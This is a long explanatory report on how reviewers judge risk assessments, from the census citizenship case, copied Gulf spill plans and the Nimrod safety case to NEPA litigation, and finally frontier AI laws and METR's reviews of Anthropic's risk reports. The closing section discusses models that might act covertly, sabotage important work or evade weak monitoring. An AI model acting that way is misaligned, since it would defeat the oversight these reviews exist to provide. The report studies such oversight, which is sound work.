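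In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts set out the evidence on why Commerce Secretary Ross added a citizenship question to the census. Ross had begun working on the question about a week after he took office, and nothing from that period mentioned voting rights. One of his aides looked for another department that would ask for the data, trying the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross had spoken to the Attorney General. Ross then presented their letter requesting the data as the reason for his decision.

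Roberts called the explanation "contrived". He wrote that judicial review would become an "empty ritual" if courts accepted such reasons (The Texas Tribune, *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold*, 2019). The Court voted five to four to send the decision back to the department.

Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's action as a pretext, according to the Independent Women's Forum's *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019). Justice Alito thought judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were his real ones. Their concern is reasonable, because most officials have several motives and opponents could use every lawsuit to search for unstated ones. Roberts partly addressed this concern by accepting that an official may start with a policy in mind, look for support for it and have other,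 unstated reasons. But the reason Ross gave seemed to have played no part in his choice.

This method depends heavily on access to documents. A court looks beyond the agency's record only after a strong showing of bad faith. In this case, the government eventually added more than 12,000 pages to the record. Without them, the justices would have had only a plausible memo from Ross and a letter that supported it. Congressional investigators needed similar access to learn that a Boeing pilot had contradicted the company's assumption about the 737 MAX.

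### Looking for copied text

Copying is easier to detect because a reviewer only has to compare two documents. In June 2010, eight weeks after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a congressional committee compared the spill response plans of five oil companies. One contractor, The Response Group, had written all five, each more than 500 pages long. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said the covers were different colours but 90% of the content was identical (House Subcommittee on Energy and Environment's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010)).

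Four of the plans discussed how to protect walruses, which Markey said had not lived in the Gulf for 3 million years. Three listed a phone number for the same marine scientist, Peter Lutz, who had died in 2005, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. The campaign group PEER noticed in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* that BP's plan, dated June 2009, gave the web address of a Japanese home shopping site for one of its main equipment suppliers.

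The companies had submitted these plans with their applications to drill in deep water. The Press Herald reported that the federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, approved every one. The committee had asked for the plans only the week before the hearing, so a careful reader at the regulator could probably have found the same mistakes in a few days.

Shared text is not always a fault. The five companies worked in the same sea, faced similar hazards and hired the same contractors, so good plans would also have had much in common. The walruses show that the author had taken material from plans for somewhere else, probably the Arctic, and that nobody who knew the Gulf had corrected it. The error gave the committee a reason to distrust the rest, even though listing a wrong species would not have made the spill worse.

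BP had written in its plan that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, but it could not control the actual leak, which one committee member put at about 40,000. Four of the companies had written, in almost the same words, that they would assemble a team of technical experts if nobody could stop a blowout on the seabed. They also relied on much of the same equipment, including one stock of chemical dispersant in Mississippi. Each plan might have looked adequate to someone who read only that plan, but the companies could not all have used that stock at once.

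ExxonMobil's plan had a 40-page appendix on dealing with the press, including 13 press releases drafted in advance, and only nine pages on removing oil. Page counts are a crude measure, since a trained crew may need only a short procedure. In this case, they suggest that the author was thinking more about the press than about the crew.

Even Joe Barton, a Republican who defended the companies at the hearing, agreed that a 500-page "cookie-cutter" document was not a solution. He thought the real plan had been to hope that the blowout preventer, the valve meant to seal the well, would work. Ed Markey's office (2010) said afterwards that the companies had admitted their plans were an embarrassment.

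### Tracing each hazard to its closure

A risk assessment can be original, finished on time and sincere, and still fail to address the main danger. A reviewer can check for this by picking a listed hazard and tracing it to the evidence that someone dealt with it. Two organisations with a duty to check the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, failed to do this.

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed into a bay and touched a hot-air pipe. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic system to put it out. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

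The Ministry of Defence obtained a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two of its three phases and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlapped, so the percentages can't be added together. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE wrote only that further work was needed.

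At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards remained open. The ministry's project team, which was BAE's customer, should have found out, but it had given the task to a relatively junior person, did not read BAE's reports carefully and signed off the work.

The ministry's independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting, asked no searching questions, and then approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Each organisation could take some comfort from the others being involved, although none had checked the whole case.

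The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 as "Tolerable". A reviewer counting open hazards would have been alarmed in 2004 and much less so afterwards, even though the fuel and the hot pipe had not moved. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the rating is justified. For H73, that meant asking what would stop fuel from reaching the pipe, and what would put out a fire if fuel did reach it. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system.

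Haddon-Cave thought the deeper problem was a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than people assumed. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed no one. BAE's predecessor had added the permanent refuelling equipment only around 1989, two decades after the first Nimrod entered service. The RAF had also begun to fly the ageing fleet harder, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct on another Nimrod ruptured. People who expected the safety case to confirm that the aircraft was safe had little reason to look for evidence that it wasn't.

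The engineers and aircrew who used the Nimrod every day might have challenged this belief. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that nobody at their base had helped write the safety case and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases", so that authors would stop assuming the system was safe.

BAE replied that the cause of the accident would never be conclusively determined, and QinetiQ said it would learn from the review (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). BAE had a point about the physical evidence, since most of the wreckage disappeared after the crash. But whatever started the fire, BAE's own reports showed hazards that were still open.

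### How often do reviewers notice?

These cases became famous because someone eventually found the fault, so they don't show how many empty assessments pass. In New York City, two public bodies checked the same companies, which allows a rare comparison.

Since July 2023, under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to choose between job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most favoured group. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers must publish the results, including this ratio, but do not have to reach any particular figure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also largely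 let auditors decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Groves and colleagues counted only nineteen audits published by employers in the law's first six months. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites that count and notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Nineteen is very few for a city of that size, but nobody knows how many audits the law required. When an employer's website has no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

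New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The State Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller published these results in December 2025 and called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

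The 17 were potential violations, and some may have involved the same company, so they don't show that more than half the companies broke the law. But even if only half of the 17 were genuine, the city had missed most of them. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

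A missing audit should be easier to notice than a superficial one, because the reviewer does not have to judge quality. The city's results therefore suggest that an ordinary regulator, with many companies to check and no scandal to direct its attention, would catch few assessments that had all the right headings but no substance.

Lord Cullen led the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in military audits several years later. Both inquiries followed disasters, so the audits they examined may have been worse than usual. Even so, the repeated finding suggests that auditors are drawn to procedure, perhaps because checking signatures takes less technical knowledge than judging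 whether an aircraft is safe.

### When the signs mislead

Length is a poor guide to whether an assessment was box-ticking. An honest assessment of a paint-mixing room may fit on a few pages, because the room has few hazards and the precautions are well known. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and to give them a "thud factor". He wanted short documents that the people who run the equipment would read. If reviewers reward length, assessments will get longer and the important hazards will be harder to find.

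Diagrams can mislead in the same way. Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a tree, with the claim that the system is safe at the top and the evidence at the bottom. This can expose unsupported claims. But Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped to develop the method, warned that elaborate coloured charts give both authors and readers too much confidence, and Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long.

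People who write assessments also learn what reviewers look for. After the census case, a careful official would avoid sending emails about finding a justification. After the walrus error, a contractor would check the list of animals. Some of these changes improve the assessment, since someone has to read the wildlife section to correct it, but others only make the fault harder to see.

AI has made it much easier to fake a careful risk assessment. A language model can rewrite one spill plan in five styles, remove signs of copying such as walruses in a plan for the Gulf, and add a plausible reason for every risk rating. A detailed, specific explanation used to be a sign that somebody had spent time on the problem, because it was tedious to fake, but it is now much weaker evidence of that. Authors can also use AI to find real gaps in their work, so finding that a model wrote some of the text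 proves little by itself. Reviewers can use the same tools to compare hundreds of plans, which would have exposed the Gulf plans, or to list every open hazard in a long report, which would have exposed the Nimrod case.

Reviewers will probably have to rely more on facts they can check outside the document, such as when a company signed a contract, whether it fitted a fire extinguisher or how a charger performs in a laboratory, because AI-written text does not change those facts.

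### What to ask of any assessment

A reviewer with limited time could begin with these questions:

- **What could the organisation still change when the authors finished?** The reviewer should compare the date with contracts, public announcements and the planned launch, and ask what it would have cost to stop.
- **Which result would have led to a different decision?** Authors should be able to name one. Better still, they can point to something that the organisation redesigned, delayed or abandoned because of the work.
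- **Do the people who run the system recognise the description?** An hour with an operator may reveal more than another consultant's report.
- **Which parts could describe only this project?** If the reviewer can change the company's name without making anything false, the authors have probably not examined their own product.
- **What happened to the worst hazard on the list?** The reviewer should ask who closed it, on what evidence, and whether anyone disagreed.
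- **Which unfavourable results did the authors leave out?** The reviewer needs the full list of tests, including any that staff stopped early or repeated, and a named person who confirms that it is complete.
- **What do the authors not know, and have they tried to find out?** South Wales Police could not say whether their facial recognition software was biased, and had never had it tested.
- **Can the reviewer check one important claim independently?** The European Commission did this when it had testers buy chargers and toys from Temu. The reviewer should choose the claim without telling the authors in advance, so that they have to take equal care with all of them.

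## What happens when an assessment fails, and do later ones improve?

The consequences of an inadequate assessment depend mostly on whether the activity can continue while someone corrects the assessment. A drug company that leaves out a necessary study cannot sell the drug, but an American agency that leaves one out may only have to write it while construction continues. It is harder to tell whether these failures improve later assessments, and most of the evidence concerns one American statute, NEPA.

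### Vacatur or remand

An American court that finds a NEPA violation usually sends the decision back to the agency (a remand). It must also decide whether to cancel the approval in the meantime (vacatur). The Congressional Research Service calls vacatur the "ordinary" remedy. But WilmerHale says that since *Seven County*, judges have tended to leave approvals in force if the error was limited and cancellation would have severe practical consequences.

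Many courts use a test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), which weighs the seriousness of the agency's errors against the disruption that vacating its decision would cause. After *Seven County*, they also ask whether the agency might reject the project after studying it more fully.

Stopping a project becomes more disruptive as construction advances. The law firm WilmerHale advises project sponsors that starting construction can strengthen their case against vacatur. A company therefore has a reason to build quickly while a lawsuit is pending.

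Two planned gas export terminals in southern Texas kept their approvals even though a court found both the original review and its replacement inadequate. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit found faults in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's review but left the approvals in force, because it expected the Commission to correct the faults and thought vacating the approvals would endanger the projects' financing. The Commission reviewed the projects again, but in August 2024 the court found new errors and ordered the approvals vacated. In March 2025 it changed that order to a remand, which left the approvals in place. According to *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, the court had concluded that the errors were not fundamental enough to throw the projects into disarray.

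Courts can also choose a remedy between cancelling an approval and leaving it fully in force. In a 2025 case about oil and gas leases, the Ninth Circuit left the leases in force but banned work that would disturb the ground until the agency had finished its analysis. The Scottish judge in the Jackdaw and Rosebank cases similarly let the developers continue building but not extract oil or gas without a new approval.

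### Would the outcome have been the same?

English courts can quash an unlawful planning permission, leaving the developer without one. But since 2015 the High Court has had to refuse a remedy in judicial review if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different if the authority had acted lawfully. The court can disregard this rule only for reasons of exceptional public interest.

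The UK Supreme Court had long held a similar discretion and used it in *Champion v North Norfolk District Council* (2015). The council had approved grain silos and a lorry park near a protected river without properly deciding whether the project needed an environmental assessment. The Court agreed that this was unlawful but let the permission stand, because the council and its expert advisers had investigated the pollution risk and nothing suggested that a proper procedure would have changed the decision.

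The English and American rules both require a judge to guess what a better assessment would have led to, but a judge's doubt has different effects under each. An English judge who is unsure cannot find that the outcome was "highly likely" to have been the same, so the rule does not block a remedy. Under *Seven County*, an unsure judge may leave the approval in force because there is no particular reason to expect a refusal.

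Both rules save time when the error was trivial, but they also protect an authority that had made its decision before the assessment began, when it was most likely to treat the assessment as a formality.

### Why the same gap can be cheap or ruinous

| Regime | Usual consequence of an inadequate assessment | Can the activity continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear or drug approval | No permission until the applicant fills the gap | No |
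| English planning | Quashing, unless the outcome would very likely have been the same | Not without a new permission |
| US environmental review | Remand, with or without vacatur | Often |
| EU data protection | Fine, order to stop processing, or both | Only if the authority allows it |
| EU platform regulation | Fine and a plan of correction | Usually |

A nuclear inspector can withhold permission until a company has studied what happens if one sensor fails, even if the failure turns out to be harmless. If the company has borrowed €5 billion at 6% interest, each year of waiting costs it €300 million, which is more than the Commission fined Temu. The company will therefore do a great deal to satisfy the inspector, as Hitachi-GE did when it added its air filters.

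A platform with a similar gap can keep operating while it negotiates a plan to correct it. The fine may be large, but the company can weigh it against what the service earns. If the company does not carry out the plan, the Commission can impose further penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

The effect of an order to stop processing data depends on how much the business needs the data. The airport operator Aena had to suspend facial recognition, but its passengers could still show a boarding pass. A chatbot company that could not process conversations would have no product. South Wales Police lost a court challenge over its data protection impact assessment but received no such order, only a declaration that it had broken the law.

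### How often do agencies lose?

American agencies win most NEPA cases. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster permits, examined more than 1,400 cases in trial and appeals courts in *The Procedural Hangover*. Judges found a legal flaw and ordered a remedy in 26% of the rulings. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7% of projects spent more than six years.

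The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covered only appeals, 387 of them from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and the final ruling came an average of 4.2 years after the agency published its review. *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, pointed out that this average overstates how long an ordinary lawsuit takes, because an appeal is usually the second stage.

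Danko and colleagues are environmental lawyers, two of them at consulting firms. They found that agencies won outright in 71% of appeals decided in 2025 and in 92% of those decided after *Seven County*, though only about a dozen came after it.

Researchers disagree about how common NEPA lawsuits are. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, used White House data on 1,499 court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that opponents challenged one in 450 NEPA decisions. They concluded that critics may overstate the burden. The Wilburforce Foundation paid for the research but had no say in the method or the text. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, studied 355 major projects that had needed a full environmental impact statement and found that 28% of them faced lawsuits.

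Both figures can be right, because most federal decisions are small and nobody has a reason to sue over them. Bennon and Wilson's study is more relevant to a company planning a pipeline. They found lawsuits over half of all pipelines, nearly two-thirds of solar projects and 38% of wind projects. Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* found challenges to a third of solar projects and half of wind projects, so the rate for each technology depends heavily on which projects the researchers counted.

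The Breakthrough Institute uses the Smokey Project, a plan to reduce wildfire risk on about 7,000 acres of Californian forest, as an example of the harm delay can do. An environmental group sued in 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a court found the review inadequate and stopped the work. It lifted the order in March 2018, after the Forest Service supplied more information. In 2020 the largest fire in the state's history burned the whole area. The Institute concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed. The court had lifted its order more than two years before the fire, so the lawsuit cannot explain all the delay.

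### What a win rate cannot show

Eric Biber, an environmental law scholar, argued in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) that the Institute's success rates are weak evidence of whether the lawsuits had merit. The Institute's data leave out many settled cases, and the threat of a lawsuit may improve or worsen projects that never reach court.

Opponents also choose their cases according to their chances of winning. Suppose they bring 50 lawsuits and win 13, a success rate of 26%. The courts then become more deferential, so opponents bring only their 20 strongest cases and win five. Their success rate barely changes, at 25%, but they win less than half as many cases.

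The judge also affects whether an assessment holds up in court. Adelman and Glicksman studied 15 years of NEPA cases and found that judges' political affiliation had the most influence when NEPA's aims conflicted with the politics of the president in power. An agency could therefore start losing more often even if its assessments were no worse than before.

### Are the statements getting shorter and faster?

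Early impact statements were short. Bennon and Wilson report that state highway departments drafted 423 of them in the summer of 1971, most under 15 pages. The Council on Environmental Quality (2019) found a median length of 403 pages, excluding appendices, in a sample of draft statements whose final versions appeared by the end of 2017.

Congress set page limits in 2023. The median length of statements on energy projects then fell from 260 to 212 pages, according to *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a report for the Clean Air Task Force, which campaigns for low-carbon energy. The report counts every 500 words as a page, so its figures are not comparable with the Council's. About 35% of the newer statements still exceeded 300 pages, the limit for extraordinarily complex projects. The report does not count appendices, where agencies may have moved some of the material, or examine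 whether the shorter statements were better or worse.

Agencies have also become faster. The median time from announcing a statement to finishing it fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which the Biden White House published a week before it left office. Congress's two-year deadline cannot explain most of the drop, because the median had already reached 2.5 years in 2021 and the deadline did not exist until 2023.

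Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent less time on their statements faced more lawsuits, and warned that strict deadlines could increase litigation. But the correlation does not show that the same agency would avoid lawsuits by taking longer, because agencies do different kinds of work. Some highway projects take years and have local support, while a quick decision to log a forest may have determined opponents.

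### Did the predictions come true?

Courts rarely compare a project's actual effects with the forecast, but researchers sometimes do. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) tested 865 predictions about 28 British projects through site visits, interviews and document checks.

| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 |
|---|---|---|
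| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% |

Wood and colleagues found that nearly four in five of the predictions they could check were accurate or nearly so. They could not check the others mainly because nobody had collected the data, the prediction was too vague, or its timing made it untestable. They found only six effects that nobody had predicted, which is encouraging, though people are less likely to notice effects they are not monitoring.

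The result does not show that legal review made the forecasts accurate. Many effects of a building project are easy to predict, and Wood and colleagues had no comparison group of similar projects that faced no review. The number of untestable predictions is a clearer failure, because authors cannot learn from a forecast that nobody can check. Lawyers may encourage vagueness, since a vague prediction is harder to prove wrong.

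### Do authors think harder or write defensively?

There is good evidence that the process changes projects. Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, examined 108 American impact statements over 22 years and found that public comments led to substantive changes in 62% of cases. Agencies altered their plans to limit damage in 45 cases and credited the public every time. They seldom switched to a different preferred option. Stava and colleagues give the rate as 11% in one place and 20% (21 of 104 cases) in another.

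The agencies supplied these explanations themselves, and an agency that wants to look responsive has reason to credit the public. Some may also have left a concession out of the draft so they could offer it later. Even so, a change in 62% of cases would be hard to explain if agencies always made up their minds before consulting. The study does not show how many of the changes helped the environment, or whether agencies would have listened without the threat of a lawsuit.

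The evidence for defensive writing comes mostly from the US Forest Service. Mortimer, Stern and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental and social risks*, surveyed its project leaders about why they had chosen a full EIS over a shorter assessment. Only 31% of the 106 respondents put likely environmental effects, the legal test, among their top three reasons, according to a summary by Dave Seesholtz, one of the researchers, in *NEPA for the 21st Century Papers* (2020). Public interest or controversy was among the top three for 72%, and the likelihood of lawsuits and appeals for 49%. One official said in an interview that the agency's lawyers preferred a full EIS because it was "easier to defend in court".

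Mortimer and colleagues found that in lawsuits from 1989 to 2006, the Forest Service defended its shorter assessments as successfully as its longer ones. They concluded that the longer ones may have wasted time and money. That conclusion is less secure than the survey result, because officials wrote the longer assessments for more controversial projects, which may have been harder to defend. An equal success rate could therefore mean that the extra work helped. A controversial project may also deserve more public discussion even if its physical effects are modest.

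Bennon and Wilson cite early research on the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other waterworks. Corps districts that opponents had sued put significantly more effort than average into their environmental impact statements. This finding fits both explanations, because the extra effort could have gone into studying effects on fish or into answering every conceivable objection.

Defensive work can also take money from later checks. *Review of NEPA Decisions*, which covers research on the Forest Service, notes that planning often diverts staff and funds from environmental monitoring. Without monitoring, the agency cannot find out which of its predictions were wrong.

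On this evidence, the prospect of review probably encourages both defensive writing and harder thinking. The evidence for defensive writing is more direct because officials admitted that lawsuits influenced their choices, but they were describing one agency almost two decades ago. The evidence for harder thinking is that real projects changed, though there is no proof that judicial review caused the changes.

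A better test would be to grade an agency's assessments before and after it lost in court, and compare them with those of a similar agency that had not lost. Biber suggests following every project of an important type, such as transmission lines, from proposal to outcome, whether or not anyone sues. He acknowledges that this would still miss projects that people never proposed because they feared a lawsuit.

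## Who checks frontier AI risk assessments now, and against what standard?

EU law lets a regulator decide whether a frontier AI developer has assessed its risks well enough. California and New York mostly require the developer to publish what it does and to tell the truth about it. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on an assessment under any of these laws. The most detailed reviews have come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

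### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art" and assess and reduce the risks it could cause across the EU. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2026. They are separate from OpenAI's duty to assess ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act.

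The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. Developers don't have to sign it, but one that doesn't must show that it complies in some other adequate way. A signatory sends the AI Office a report on each new model, which must include:

- a description of the model, what it can do and how people are likely to use it;
- a justification of why its risks are acceptable, with the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold;
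- the methods and results of the risk assessment, including randomly chosen samples of the model's output;
- reports from outside evaluators, or the reasons for having none.

The developer must cover at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model.

The standard of adequacy depends mainly on the terms "state of the art" and "acceptable". The AI Office can judge the state of the art by what other developers and researchers do. Acceptability is harder to judge because each developer writes its own criteria for the risks it must find acceptable before releasing a model. The Code sets no maximum probability of disaster, unlike the illustrative safety case, in which a developer had to show that the yearly chance was below one in ten million. The AI Office therefore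 has to judge the developer's criteria as well as its evidence.

The AI Office can demand documents, and it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But nobody has to approve the report before the developer releases the model. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim one on time.

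### A good assessment, or only a published one?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths in one incident. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

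SB 53 does not set a minimum quality for companies' safety frameworks or risk assessments. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to publish the required documents, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A company that promises six demanding tests and runs only five has therefore broken the law, even though it did more testing than a company that complied by promising and running two easy ones.

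This gives companies a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accused Anthropic of writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main safety policy and had no binding provisions on internal use of its models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. That may be true, but the company also made fewer promises that a state could enforce.

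SB 53's rule against misleading statements could still let a court examine the quality of a risk assessment. The rule exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". If a company wrongly declared its risk low and relied on this exemption, the court would probably have to ask what evidence the company had.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. It adds an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this substantive test.

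### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most closely resembles drug approval, because a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is less clear what a developer would have to show. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

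Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic's bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin argued that it set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

The lack of rulings so far is unsurprising, since the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Developers send it their model reports in confidence, so it could be disputing one now without the public knowing. The lawsuits over how OpenAI tested ChatGPT rely mostly on product liability and consumer protection law, not on these statutes.

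### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own safety policy. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organised much like a safety case, with eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It also argues that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, citing its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, and its own alignment tests. It argues that its safeguards would probably prevent most other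 kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

In October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, although METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

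Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

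Anthropic and METR both concluded that the risk was low. But the argument that a model is too limited to pose much risk gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic will then have to rely more on its safeguards and its evidence of alignment, which METR found less convincing.

METR had reached similarly mixed verdicts before. The first of these reviews, METR (2025), covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk that two Claude models might sabotage important work at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR warned that its own review methods would not stand up to a developer that tried to game them. When Anthropic wrote a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It based its judgement partly on the model having already been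 in public use for weeks.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February report, on whether a model could automate research. It looked at whether Anthropic had given enough information and reasoned rigorously, and at what would reduce the risk. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the report's evidence to go on. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

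The conclusions may well have been correct each time, but METR relied partly on evidence that became available only after release, so a reviewer deciding whether to permit the release would not have had it.

### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

METR had much better access for its next project. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

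They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR thought AI might account for about 80% of the speed-up. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, the pace without its help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

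The estimate matters for adequacy because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it called exceeding two "plausible", although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

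METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A regulator that checked only for false statements would have had trouble faulting Anthropic's wording, because the estimate, 1.97, was less than two. METR could criticise the wording because it had seen how close the estimate was to two.

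The public could not check most of METR's reasoning either. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

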